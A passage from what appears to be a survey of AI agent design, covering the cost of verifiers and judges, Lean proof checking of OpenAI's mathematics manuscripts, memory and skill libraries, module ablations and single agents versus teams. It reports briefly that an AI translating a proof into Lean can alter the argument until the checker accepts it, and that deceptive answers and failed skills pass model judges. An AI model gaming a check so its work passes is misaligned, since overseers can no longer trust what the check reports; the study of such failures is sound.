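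Trained scoring models are much cheaper per check, because they read a solution once and return a number without writing anything. But reading has a cost too. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) estimates it as

2 · T · P

operations for a text of T tokens and a model with P parameters. In one of its setups, two scoring models that share most of their layers count as 8 billion parameters, and the whole system as 9.5 billion. The generator therefore accounts for only 1.5 billion, and the same computation could pay for more than six unchecked attempts instead of one checked attempt. Another setup uses two tiny scoring networks with 19 million parameters each, which add almost nothing to the cost.

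Adding judges can lower the quality of accepted answers. Suppose 20% of answers are right, and a judge accepts 95% of those. A third of the wrong answers are deceptive, and the judge accepts 80% of these but none of the other wrong answers. An answer that one judge accepts is then right 47% of the time. If three such judges make independent errors and the majority decides, they accept 99% of the right answers but also 90% of the deceptive ones, so an accepted answer is right only 45% of the time.

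Iyengar shows that taking a majority vote of k judges lowers the ceiling if it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Majority votes of real judges lowered the ceiling on competition mathematics but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Fixed rules such as "use the strongest model" or "ask more judges" are therefore unreliable. Iyengar instead proposes running a small trial on tasks with known answers, typically with 8 to 64 attempts per task, to measure how often the model is right and how often the verifier is wrong. A program then uses these measurements to split the budget between models, attempts and checks. Over seven benchmarks, its choices came within 0.8 points of the best split in hindsight, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short of it on at least one benchmark. But the trial needs correct labels, which are hardest to get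 on the tasks where verifiers are weakest.

### Better checks for the same tokens

Checking can produce a large gain without a larger budget. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues started with 500 generated websites and tasks such as buying a wireless mouse for under $30. Agents could complete only 48.6% of these tasks. The shop that sold the mouse had no cart page and listed the mouse at $24.99 on one page and $34.99 on another.

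The pipeline begins with ordinary programs that check links and database fields. Four GPT-4 verifiers then look for faults in page structure, content, consistency between pages and feasibility. The feasibility verifier looks for a sequence of actions that completes the task. When a verifier finds a fault, the pipeline reruns only the verifiers whose part of the site the fault could affect. It then repairs the faults, starting with those that cause others.

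| Method | Tokens per website | Usable tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4 verifier | 41,800 | 70.4 |
| Coordinated verifiers, small budget | 42,500 | 87.4 |
| Coordinated verifiers, full budget | 116,400 | 94.8 |
| AutoGen, a general framework for teams of agents | 154,200 | 88.7 |
| Majority of five outputs from one verifier | 207,400 | 79.6 |

The small-budget version used 2% more tokens than the single verifier, which is too little to explain a gain of 17 points. It also beat the majority of five, which used nearly five times as many tokens. This meets the rule that a module must beat a baseline with at least the same budget.

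The feasibility verifier, which looks for a way to complete each task as a user would, mattered more than the messages verifiers exchanged to coordinate. Removing the feasibility verifier lowered the full pipeline's share of usable tasks from 94.8% to 75.6%, while removing coordination lowered it to 88.1%.

The pipeline's own feasibility check produced these scores, so the team also used a separately written program, which found 92.9% of the full version's tasks usable. When team members replayed a sample of tasks, 91.7% worked. The token counts are less convincing because 500 websites at 116,400 tokens each would use about 58 million, but the team reports about 18 million for all its website construction.

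The repairs also helped the agents trained on the websites. A small agent trained on the repaired sites completed 37.2% of WebShop tasks, compared with 29.6% for one trained on the unrepaired sites.

### Mathematics that a computer can check

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with progress on 372 mathematics problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The model had worked on about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average compute per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If the unsuccessful problems took as long, the total is about 32 hours for each problem with a result.

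About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language for proofs, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians. A short program called the proof checker confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic. It almost never accepts an invalid proof of the statement in the code, though Lean's developers reported a bug in the checker in August 2026.

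A proof checker therefore removes the ceiling. With f = 0, a proof that passes is right no matter how many attempts the model makes. If the model has a correct argument but can't express it in Lean, the checker rejects it, but the model only has to try again. Stroebl and colleagues make the same distinction between proof checkers and unit tests.

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

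None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. This fits the idea that machine checking catches such errors, but it is weak evidence by itself. All three withdrawals trace back to one mistake, and about 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a manuscript picked at random to contain the mistake would more likely than not have had none either.

### What a pass doesn't establish

A proof checker confirms that the code proves the statement in the code. Someone still has to compare that statement with the theorem in the paper. Xena counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code and finds that for about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper's main theorem is a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but the Lean code covers only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not said that the code covered more.

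The same gap appeared in December 2026 in OpenAI's work on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere also has the same smooth structure. Lean accepted a proof that one counterexample exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that OpenAI's six manuscripts also include the broader statement that infinitely many counterexamples exist, but the theorem Lean checked does not cover that statement.

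Even a short formal statement can be subtly wrong. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include zero, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of it, which would reveal the mistake. A mistake that made the theorem easier than intended would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof.

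Other statements are too long to check at a glance. The AI company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of pages. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked all of them, and considers the proof itself the best evidence that they are right. This is reasonable, since most mistakes in the definitions would probably make the theorem false.

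Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that even if the formal statement is right, an AI system translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They find that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't match the written one. They also prove that no general method can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, although this doesn't rule out a faithful translation of a particular paper.

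A Lean proof of the right statement establishes the theorem, even if its steps differ from those in the paper's written proof. But a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the written proof can't rely on the Lean check unless the code contains that step.

Programs that pass their tests have the same weakness, usually to a greater degree, because tests cover only some inputs. If a model writes both the program and its tests, a misreading of the task can affect both. Automatic graders for mathematics often check only the final answer. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), people who read the solutions accepted fewer than the automatic grader did, and the gap remained as the number of attempts grew.

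Checks can improve a score while the product gets worse. When Zhang, Cheng and colleagues used only simple rules to check and repair their websites, the measured share of usable tasks rose from 48.6% to 53.2%, but the share that people could complete fell from 36.9% to 27.2%. Of the faults the rules reported, 96.1% were real, but the rules found only 39.4% of all faults.

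## Does memory repay its cost?

Memory is worth the overhead when later work needs the same information as earlier work and that information fits in a short text. On self-contained web tasks, a plain agent that used its tokens for extra steps did at least as well as agents with memory modules. Libraries that people prepare in advance have done better than notes that agents write themselves, but many of these libraries make no difference.

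### How memory works

Some memory serves only the current task. *Verifiable Memory* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the context window from the task history, which includes earlier steps and tool results that have left the window. Its system, VerMem, can summarize or filter the text in the window and later restore a piece of the history. Other agents keep notes in files for the same purpose.

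Memory across tasks can hold facts, workflows (instructions in plain language), skills (often program code) or lessons from past runs. The scaffold has to write an entry, store it, retrieve it when it seems relevant and insert it into the prompt.

*COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that uses all four steps. Suppose an agent has to find people aged at least 18 in a database and wrongly writes `age > 18`. The system tries up to four small changes to the query, each from the same starting state, and finds that `age >= 18` gives a better result. It saves a record of both versions, the evidence and a condition for reuse, which here is that the request includes the boundary value. The store holds up to 200 records. On a later task, the model drafts a query, the system retrieves up to three records whose conditions fit, and a small trained network picks one or none. If it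 picks one, the model reads that record and revises its draft.

Memory has two costs: the model calls that manage the entries, and the inserted text, which lengthens every later prompt.

### More memory or more steps?

The most direct test of these costs is *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (June 2026), by researchers at the software company ServiceNow. It compares three memory methods with a plain agent on 655 WebArena tasks, which use four websites: a shop, the shop's administration panel, a Reddit-style forum and GitLab, where programmers share code.

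Agent Workflow Memory writes general instructions after runs that a model judge marks as successful. Agent Skill Induction turns such runs into Python functions that the agent can call later. ReasoningBank writes a few short lessons after every run, whether the judge marks it as a success or a failure. All three build their memory during the test, one task after another.

Agents with memory could take up to 10 steps per task and the plain agent up to 15, so their budgets were only roughly equal. The table shows averages over three runs. Token counts are in thousands per task and include tokens used by the memory modules.

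| Method | Gemini 3 Flash: success (%) | Tokens | GPT-5.4-mini: success (%) | Tokens | Qwen 3.6-27B: success (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, 15 steps | 44.8 | 73.6 | 32.7 | 90.2 | 42.1 | 95.5 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 39.3 | 99.3 | 27.0 | 88.5 | 38.0 | 115.0 |
| Agent Skill Induction | 41.0 | 107.3 | 29.0 | 99.8 | 40.2 | 125.8 |
| ReasoningBank | 39.3 | 82.6 | 24.6 | 81.0 | 37.0 | 101.9 |

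The plain agent had the highest success rate with every model. With Gemini and Qwen it also used the fewest tokens, so memory gave no average gain at these budgets. With GPT-5.4-mini, two memory methods used fewer tokens than the plain agent and succeeded less often, so those comparisons are undecided. But one of the two, Agent Workflow Memory, saved only 2% of the tokens and scored nearly six points lower.

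The plain agent had a second advantage unrelated to memory. A small program pruned each web page before the model read it, removing text that appeared both in an element and in the element directly inside it. The team tested pruning and extra steps separately with Gemini 3 Flash. These are the averages over all 655 tasks, calculated from the team's results for each site.

| Plain agent | Success (%) | Tokens (thousands) |
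|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 41.4 | 72.7 |
| 10 steps, pruned pages | 42.6 | 63.9 |
| 15 steps | 45.4 | 82.7 |
| 15 steps, pruned pages | 44.8 | 73.6 |

The extra steps raised the success rate, and pruning saved about as many tokens as they used. The first row is the least favorable comparison for the memory methods. With the same 10 steps and no pruning, the plain agent did about as well as the best of them, Agent Skill Induction, and used a third fewer tokens. Memory helped on some sites. On the administration panel, Agent Skill Induction beat the 10-step plain agent by four points but trailed the 15-step agent by three.

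Giving every agent five more steps changed little. With Qwen on three of the sites, the plain agent solved 48.6% of tasks using 106,200 tokens per task, and Agent Skill Induction solved 47.4% using 145,600.

The result was closer on WorkArena, a set of office tasks in ServiceNow's software. With Qwen, the plain agent and ReasoningBank both succeeded in 55.6% of runs, but the plain agent used 109,400 tokens per task and ReasoningBank used 120,300. Agent Workflow Memory used 102,800 tokens and succeeded in 53.5% of runs, which is two fewer successes than the others, with only 99 runs per method.

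### Longer prompts and bad memories

Writing the memory often took fewer tokens than the memory added to the agent's own total. With Gemini on WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory's module used only about 6,000 tokens per task, but its agent read and wrote about 93,000, roughly 21,000 more than the ten-step plain agent. Most of that difference probably comes from the workflows in the agent's prompt, so using a cheaper model to write them would save little. By contrast, Agent Skill Induction's module used about 19,000 tokens, and its agent used about 15,000 more than the plain one.

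Stored skills often broke because they identified buttons and fields by numbers that the browser software assigns, and those numbers can change when a page reloads. A skill might click on number 1381 and then fill in number 1402. If the click reloads the page with new numbers, the second action fails or affects the wrong element. A plain agent reads the page again before every action, so it can use the new numbers. A skill could do the same only by calling the model between its actions, which would bring back most of the model calls it was meant to avoid. The skills averaged only about 2.4 actions each, so even a working skill avoided few calls.

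Agent Skill Induction tests a new skill before storing it, but if the skill fails, the agent can still finish the task without it, and the judge may then pass the skill. On the shopping site with GPT-5.4-mini, 72% of new skills failed immediately, and more than half of those still entered the library. Another skill wrote the same complaint, "It broke after just three days of use", in every refund request.

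The other two methods also depend on a judge. It is given the agent's account and sometimes the final page, but not the pages in between. On the shopping site with Gemini, about half of the workflows came from failed runs, as did 53% of the lessons that ReasoningBank labeled as successes. The counts for ReasoningBank imply that its judge accepted about 55% of successful runs and 48% of failed ones. By the odds formula in the previous section, a verdict of success from that judge is almost no evidence that the run succeeded.

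These results may not extend to every kind of memory. WebArena and WorkArena tasks rarely depend on what happened in earlier ones. The ServiceNow team also didn't test libraries prepared in advance, which can be built once and reused for many tasks.

### When later tasks depend on earlier ones

Memory looks much better when tasks share a project. SWE-ContextBench consists of programming tasks that draw on earlier work in the same code. In *Memorix*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) choose an agent's reading material once per project and reuse it, instead of searching the memory again for each task. Their agent solved 64.6% of the tasks, compared with 44.4% without memory and 59.6% for the best system that searched for each task.

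With the cost of building its memory spread over 99 tasks, Memorix cost 9.9 cents per task, compared with 8.9 cents for the agent without memory. Memorix solved about 20 percentage points more of the tasks, so its cost per solved task was lower, at 15 cents rather than 20. A fairer baseline would have given the agent without memory an extra cent per task, but that probably would not have closed the gap. In the ServiceNow test, using 14% more tokens yielded a gain of four points. Building a memory can also cost far more than it did for Memorix. For one rival system it cost $973 before the first task, or nearly $10 for each of the 99 tasks.

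COUNTERMEM also scored higher than an agent without memory and used fewer tokens. With the open model gpt-oss-120b, a ReAct agent averaged 39.0 out of 100 over mathematics, programming, database queries and logic problems, using 6.0 million tokens. With COUNTERMEM, it averaged 57.5 and used 4.4 million. Generating five candidates for each action averaged 37.5 and used 9.4 million. However, a language model chose among the five candidates, even though these tasks have automatic checkers. The token counts also exclude the training of the network that selects records.

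In a separate comparison, Pu and colleagues gave every method a budget of 6 million tokens. COUNTERMEM scored 63.5, while two strengthened versions of ReasoningBank scored 55.7 and 53.1. One kind of memory can therefore be better than another at the same budget, but the comparison didn't include an agent without memory, so it can't show whether memory is a better use of tokens than extra steps. The budget again excludes training, and the paper doesn't specify how the tokens were divided between building the memory and solving tasks.

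COUNTERMEM's advantage probably comes largely from the conditions attached to its records. The team tested it on tasks that looked like earlier ones but needed a different answer, such as finding people strictly older than 18. Using a record made the outcome worse in 11.8% of cases, and in 34.2% when the team removed the conditions. The figure for ReasoningBank, which has no such conditions, was 27.6%. A larger memory also isn't always better, since ReasoningBank's score on new tasks rose and then fell as it stored lessons from more tasks.

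### Summarizing a long history

Within a task, agents usually use memory because the history has become too long. The agent from the earlier examples starts with 2,000 tokens and adds 500 per step, so it reads 470,000 tokens over 40 steps. If a model call replaces the history with a 500-token summary after every ten steps, the run needs three summaries. The agent then reads 185,000 tokens in its steps and 22,000 in the summary calls, or 207,000 in total.

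That is 56% fewer tokens, but the saving in money is smaller. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal input price, the full history costs the same as 66,350 uncached tokens and the summarized one the same as 41,400. Writing the summaries adds the equivalent of another 7,500 if output tokens cost five times as much as uncached input tokens, which brings the saving down to 26%. Summarizing still saves money because it changes the old text only three times, whereas the placeholders that Yang, Dong and colleagues tested changed it at nearly every step.

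The calculation assumes that the summary keeps everything the agent needs. If the summary leaves out an error message, the agent may repeat the action that caused the error. VerMem can restore parts of the history, a feature meant for such cases.

Sun and colleagues compared VerMem with three other memory systems at several token budgets. They tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on two text games and a simulated world of simple instructions. With 2,500 tokens per task, the model succeeded 44.3% of the time using VerMem and 39.0% using AgeMem, the next best system. It needed about 2,080 tokens to reach 40% with VerMem and 2,600 with AgeMem.

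The budgets count only tokens used during the tasks, not VerMem's training, which used a larger model as a teacher and two verifiers. That training matters. A version of VerMem with the same memory operations but no feedback from the verifiers averaged 41.8 over five benchmarks, compared with 42.0 for AgeMem and 48.0 for the full version. Like the COUNTERMEM comparison, the budget curves include no agent without memory. They also don't isolate summarizing, which is one of seven operations, so they are weak evidence about whether summaries alone are worth the computation they require.

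### Skill files that people write

A skill file contains instructions for a type of task, often with scripts and templates. People write it before the agent starts, so the agent only has to read it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such files on 87 specialist tasks with 18 combinations of model and scaffold. With the files, the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved. Gains were largest in natural science (28.8 percentage points) and smaller in software engineering (11.6).

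Compact and standard-length skill files raised scores by 19.0 and 21.5 points, respectively, while comprehensive documentation raised them by 0.7. When three of the agents wrote their own skill files before starting, they scored 8 to 12 points lower than with no files. The agents sometimes never found the files again, and some of the files were wrong.

The 16.6-point average is probably too high for skill files in general. Li and colleagues rejected proposed tasks on which the files made no measurable difference, which favors tasks where the files help. They also didn't give the agents without files any extra budget.

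In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found almost no average benefit from programming skill files. They took 98 public files and wrote ten tasks for each, based on what the file covered. Over 3,920 pairs of runs, agents passed 76.6% of checks without the file and 76.9% with it. Four files helped significantly, two did harm, and 92 had no clear effect. With 98 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone could produce up to about five significant results, so some of these six may be luck.

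The best of the six is convincing, however. It explains how to use a standard library for program settings, and it raised the pass rate by 17.7 points. Agents used the library in all 40 runs with the file but in only 20 of the 40 without it. In the other 20, they wrote their own code, which often failed.

A skill file can also mislead an agent when it resembles the task too closely. One task specified a folder for four new files, and the skill file's template used a different folder. The file was relevant and its advice was sound, but Claude Haiku 4.5 treated the template's example as an instruction and used the wrong folder. It passed only two of the 16 checks with the skill file and all 16 without it.

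The two benchmarks disagree partly because of how their tasks were chosen and partly because of what models already know. A skill file is most useful when it supplies a procedure the agent would otherwise leave out. Current models rarely need help with common programming tools but may need much more with an unusual laboratory file format.

Automatically written skill files can help agents if the writing process includes enough testing. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly revises its skill files. Agents passed 60.7% of SkillsBench tasks with these files, 56.4% with files written by people and 45.5% with none. The revision adds to the work of building the library, so its value depends on how often agents use the library.

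### How many uses does a library need?

Suppose a library costs F tokens to build. If a plain agent uses c tokens per task and an agent with the library uses v, the library breaks even after

n = F / (c − v)

tasks. If v is as large as c, it never does.

Suppose F is 2 million tokens and the plain agent takes 15 steps, so it reads 82,500 tokens by the earlier formula. The library adds a skill file to every prompt. The file is 1,200 tokens long, about the median for the public files that Li and colleagues collected. The result depends on how many steps the file saves.

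| Steps with the library | Tokens read per task | Tasks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54,500 | 72 |
| 12 | 71,400 | 181 |
| 13 | 80,600 | 1,053 |
| 14 | 90,300 | Never |

Saving one step isn't enough, because the model rereads the file in all the others. Caching could lower the file's cost.

A library can also reduce the tokens used per solved task by raising the success rate. Suppose it saves no steps, so each attempt takes 100,500 tokens, but success rises from 45% to 60%. The plain agent uses 82,500 / 0.45, or about 183,300 tokens per solved task. At a 60% success rate, the agent with the library could use 110,000 tokens per attempt and match that figure. It uses 9,500 fewer, so it would take 211 tasks to offset the tokens used to build the library. If success rose only to 50%, the library would never break even.

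Measured break-even points vary just as widely. *User as Code* (2026) describes a system that converts a user's history into structured code that a model can query. Conversion costs about 10 cents, and each question then costs 0.14 cents, compared with nearly 4 cents for rereading the whole history, so the system breaks even at the third question. *AgentProofBench* (2026) compares using reusable programs to check web tasks against asking a model to judge each time. The programs typically broke even after 10 to 12 uses, although the range was 2 to 36.

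Skills that agents write from their own runs have a worse record. In *EvoClawBench*, Peng, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents write skills for a task and then attempt it in a fresh workspace. Among the cases tested after a first attempt, the best result was MiniMax-M2.7's improvement from 91.0% to 94.5%, but the whole process used almost four times as many tokens as solving the task directly. On a subset of 12 tasks, the skills never broke even in tokens or money, though they did save time after 9 to 14 uses.

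A library also has to stay correct until it breaks even. If a website changes its layout every 50 tasks, a library that needs 72 tasks to break even will lose money each time. An outdated library can be worse than none. In tests by Zhang, Song and colleagues, agents passed 37.8% of tasks when given documents for the wrong version of Torch, a machine-learning package, compared with 71.1% with no documents and 75.6% with the right ones.

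## Is a full set of modules, or a team of agents, better than a simple agent?

A full set of modules has rarely beaten a well-chosen smaller set, and on one set of questions, tools alone did better than tools combined with all the other modules. Teams of agents usually do as well as or worse than a single agent with the same resources. The clearest exceptions are tasks that divide into independent parts.

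### Why testing modules one at a time can mislead

Engineers usually test a module by adding it to a plain agent or by removing it from a finished system. The two tests can give different results because a module's effect depends on what else is in the scaffold. For example, a planner might help an agent that keeps no notes, but if the agent does keep notes, the planner might only repeat what they already contain.

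The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, averages over all these situations. Suppose an engineer builds an agent by adding its modules one by one, in every possible order, and records how much the score changes each time a given module goes in. The average of those changes is the module's Shapley value. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, write it as

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

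where n is the number of modules, S is any set of them that leaves out module i, |S| is the number of modules in S, and v is the score of an agent with those modules. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the modules in S come before i.

Suppose a model scores 20 with no modules, 50 with tools, 18 with planning and 44 with both. There are two possible orders.

| Order | Change from adding tools | Change from adding planning |
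|---|---|---|
| Tools first | 50 − 20 = +30 | 44 − 50 = −6 |
| Planning first | 44 − 18 = +26 | 18 − 20 = −2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +28 | −4 |

The values add up to 24, the full agent's gain over the bare model. Someone who compared only those two systems might credit planning with part of that gain, although it lowered the score in both orders.

This method needs many tests because every combination of modules must be scored. Five modules take 32 tests, and ten take 1,024. Each module's value is an average across combinations, so a module with a negative value can still belong in the best combination.

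### All 32 combinations of five modules

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested every combination of planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. The tasks were HotpotQA questions, scored from 0 to 1 with partial credit for overlapping words, and GSM8K word problems.

On HotpotQA, Liu ran the main combinations ten times with Llama-3.1-8B, using 100 questions per run. Tools alone averaged 0.233, compared with 0.177 for the full set, and scored higher in eight of the ten runs. Of ten larger combinations, six were clearly worse than tools alone. The other four, including tools plus memory (0.227) and tools plus planning (0.222), were not clearly different from tools alone.

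On GSM8K, the same model needed more than tools. Each row of this table adds one module to the row above.

| Modules | GSM8K problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Tools | 22 |
| + reflection | 33 |
| + structured reasoning | 43 |
| + memory | 42 |
| + planning (the full set) | 24 |

The best combination had three modules, and planning caused almost all the damage to the full set's score. Each score comes from a single run on 100 problems, so a difference of a few points means little, but a fall of 18 points is hard to explain by chance. The table also contradicts Liu's conclusion that adding the most helpful module at each step would stop at tools alone on GSM8K. By these scores, this method would add reflection, then structured reasoning, and reach the best combination.

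The Shapley values for the 8-billion-parameter model show how much depends on tools.

| Module | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

On HotpotQA, tools account for 70% of the total absolute value across the modules. That share is too high, because the tools module also contained the command for submitting an answer, and agents without it often failed to submit one. On GSM8K, the five values add up to 0.24, which is also the full set's score, so the agent with no modules must have scored about zero. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B, a similar model, got about 43% of much harder competition problems right with a majority vote, so the zero must come largely from the missing command.

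With the larger Llama-3.1-70B on HotpotQA, the full set scored 0.372, tools alone 0.369, and tools plus reflection 0.441. Applying the formula to all 32 of Liu's scores for this model gives +0.302 for tools, −0.023 for planning and about zero for reflection. Reflection's value is near zero because it raised the score by 0.072 when added to tools alone, but lowered it by 0.057 when added to the other four modules. An engineer's decision to keep reflection would therefore depend on whether they tested it by adding it to a tools-only agent or by removing it from the full set. Each score comes from one run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

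The gap almost disappeared with Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 0.396 with tools alone and 0.398 with the full set. With the full set, the model still had to read the four extra modules' instructions at every step.

Apart from the tools, each module in the experiment was just a few lines in the prompt. The planning module was a 295-character instruction to plan information-gathering before each action, and the memory module was an instruction to keep track of confirmed facts. A separate planner, or a memory that stores text outside the context window, could behave quite differently.

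Runs also had at most four steps, so everything still fit in the context window and a memory module could add little. The model could write only 256 tokens per step. An agent told to write a plan, a list of facts, a chain of reasoning and a reflection could use up those tokens before it wrote its action, and this alone might explain much of why the full set did worse. Liu tested the effect of prompt length by replacing modules with meaningless text of the same length, and the score fell to about 0.03. But agents without tools averaged 0.043, so this control doesn't show whether a longer prompt harms an agent that has tools.

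### Modules that suit each other

Memory and reflection look much better in longer tasks. *AgentSpec* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a framework in which modules have standard inputs and outputs, so a researcher can replace one without rewriting the others. Its main test is DeliveryBench, in which an agent works as a courier in a simulated city and must manage orders, deadlines and supplies. The score is profit per hour, averaged over three runs with GPT-5 mini.

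| Way of choosing actions | Simple memory | MemoryBank |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 8.54 | 30.67 |
| Plan-and-Solve, which plans first | 6.18 | 26.78 |

The simple memory returns raw observations, while MemoryBank also keeps summaries of past experience and general lessons about the city. Chen and colleagues conclude that planning works best with this more abstract memory, and the planning agent's profit more than quadrupled with MemoryBank. But the ReAct agent earned more than the planning agent with either memory. The scores are good evidence for MemoryBank on this task and suggest that an agent with a planner needs a suitable memory, but they don't support adding the planner.

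Reflection raised profits in every combination selected for this test, and the weak combinations gained most. In one run, the courier kept failing to pack a bag because its commands were invalid. With reflection, it inspected the bag, found the missing details and carried on. Checking tends to help when an agent has new information to check against, and here the agent had the environment's rejection of its commands. In Liu's HotpotQA runs, a reflecting agent usually had only another passage of text to check against.

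Chen and colleagues also found that the best modules varied with the environment. In MiniGrid, where the tasks are short and symbolic, memory helped less consistently. With Qwen3.5-9B, some combinations of modules used similar numbers of tokens but earned very different profits, so extra tokens alone can't explain every gain. But the researchers did not give the simpler agents a larger token budget to match the heavier ones, so the gains from reflection still lack a fair baseline.

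How a model is trained affects which modules help it. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on DeliveryBench with no added modules, and its profit rose from −3.07 to 5.80. Adding ReAct and one of three richer memories to the trained model lowered its profit to between 4.03 and 5.02. When they instead trained the model with a summary of its history after every eight actions, the same additions raised its profit from 5.48 to between 6.57 and 8.27. The model seems to use a memory better if it has seen similar text in training.

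CapaBench, the benchmark in *Who's the MVP?*, also uses Shapley values, but to measure the effect of changing the model behind each module. Its agent always has four modules: planning, reasoning, action and reflection. Llama-3-8B runs all four by default, and Yang and colleagues replace it with the model being tested in every combination of roles, which gives 16 agents. A high value for planning therefore means that a better model makes a better planner, not that the agent needs a planner, because every agent in the test has one. Yang and colleagues report that combining the modules with high values consistently raised success rates. This is useful to someone who can afford a strong model for only some of an agent's calls, but it doesn't conflict with Liu's negative value for planning.

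### One agent or a team on the same budget

In a team, several agents work on one task and read each other's messages, and each has its own context window. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect little from this. If one agent can read the full context C, and a team passes on messages M written from that context, the messages can't contain more information about the right answer Y than the context did:

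I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

A perfect reader therefore never does worse by reading everything itself. Real models are imperfect readers, so a team that sorts or filters the material well could still do better without violating the inequality.

Tran and Kiela compared one agent with five kinds of team on questions that require several linked facts. They used four models and two benchmarks, and gave each system the same limit on thinking tokens. In the sequential team, a planner splits the question into steps for a chain of workers. In the subtask team, the workers take separate parts in parallel. The role team has two solvers, a fact finder and a skeptic. In the debate team, two agents criticize each other's answers. In the ensemble, a judge picks one of several independent answers.

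| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent (% correct) | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

With a limit of 100 tokens, most teams scored higher than the single agent, but none of the systems can reason usefully with so few. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent scored three points higher than the best team, and with 10,000, three of the teams nearly matched it. The single agent's advantage is therefore limited to moderate budgets. At large budgets, the choice between one agent and a team hardly affects accuracy.

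Debate beat the single agent in some cases. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder benchmark and a limit of 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% and the single agent scored 41.9%. But Gemini models often use far fewer thinking tokens than the limit allows. In a sample with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the sequential team produced about twice as many thinking tokens as the single agent under the same limit. When Tran and Kiela prompted the single Pro agent to analyze the question at more length, its score rose to 45.5%, which removed most of debate's lead.

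The single agent and the team also failed in different ways. Of 1,175 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 correctly only as a single agent and 72 correctly only as a sequential team. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes led it to an answer the single agent had missed, but it also drifted away from the question. In 23 cases, the team wrote the right answer in its reasoning and then gave a different one.

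In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) tested a more typical team, with a planner, an executor that chooses the actions, and a critic that steps in when the executor gets stuck. One 7-billion-parameter model played all three roles. An automatic search improved the prompts, with the same number of model calls for the team as for the single agent.

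On 134 ALFWorld tasks, the search raised the single agent's success rate from 65.7% to 75.4%. The team reached 76.9%, which is two more tasks and could easily be chance. The team made 32.2 model calls per task, compared with 18.0 for the single agent, or about 42 calls per solved task compared with 24. On WebShop, the single agent scored 0.245 and the team 0.185.

The team's improvement came from the executor. The search added no instructions to the planner's and critic's defaults. The planner ran 537 times and the critic 163 times over the test, but they had little influence on the actions. When Dylan and colleagues allowed the team two to three times as many calls for its search, it only tied with the single agent, at 73.9%.

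The budget was equal only during the search for prompts. In the final test, the team made nearly twice as many calls and still showed no clear gain, which strengthens the case against it. But when one small model plays every role, each role adds little information that the others lack. The planner, actor and rater in Starace's GAIA test also shared one model, but it was much stronger and they did well, although they had different tools from the plain agent.

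### Nine studies of teams

Evidence from a wider set of studies is similar. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied PACE's rule for fair comparisons to 516 team configurations from nine studies. In 356 of them (69%), a simpler system that used no more of the matched resources did at least as well. In 51 (10%), the team beat a simpler system that used at least as much of those resources. Results for the other 109 were inconclusive.

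| Baseline | Average difference for the team (points) |
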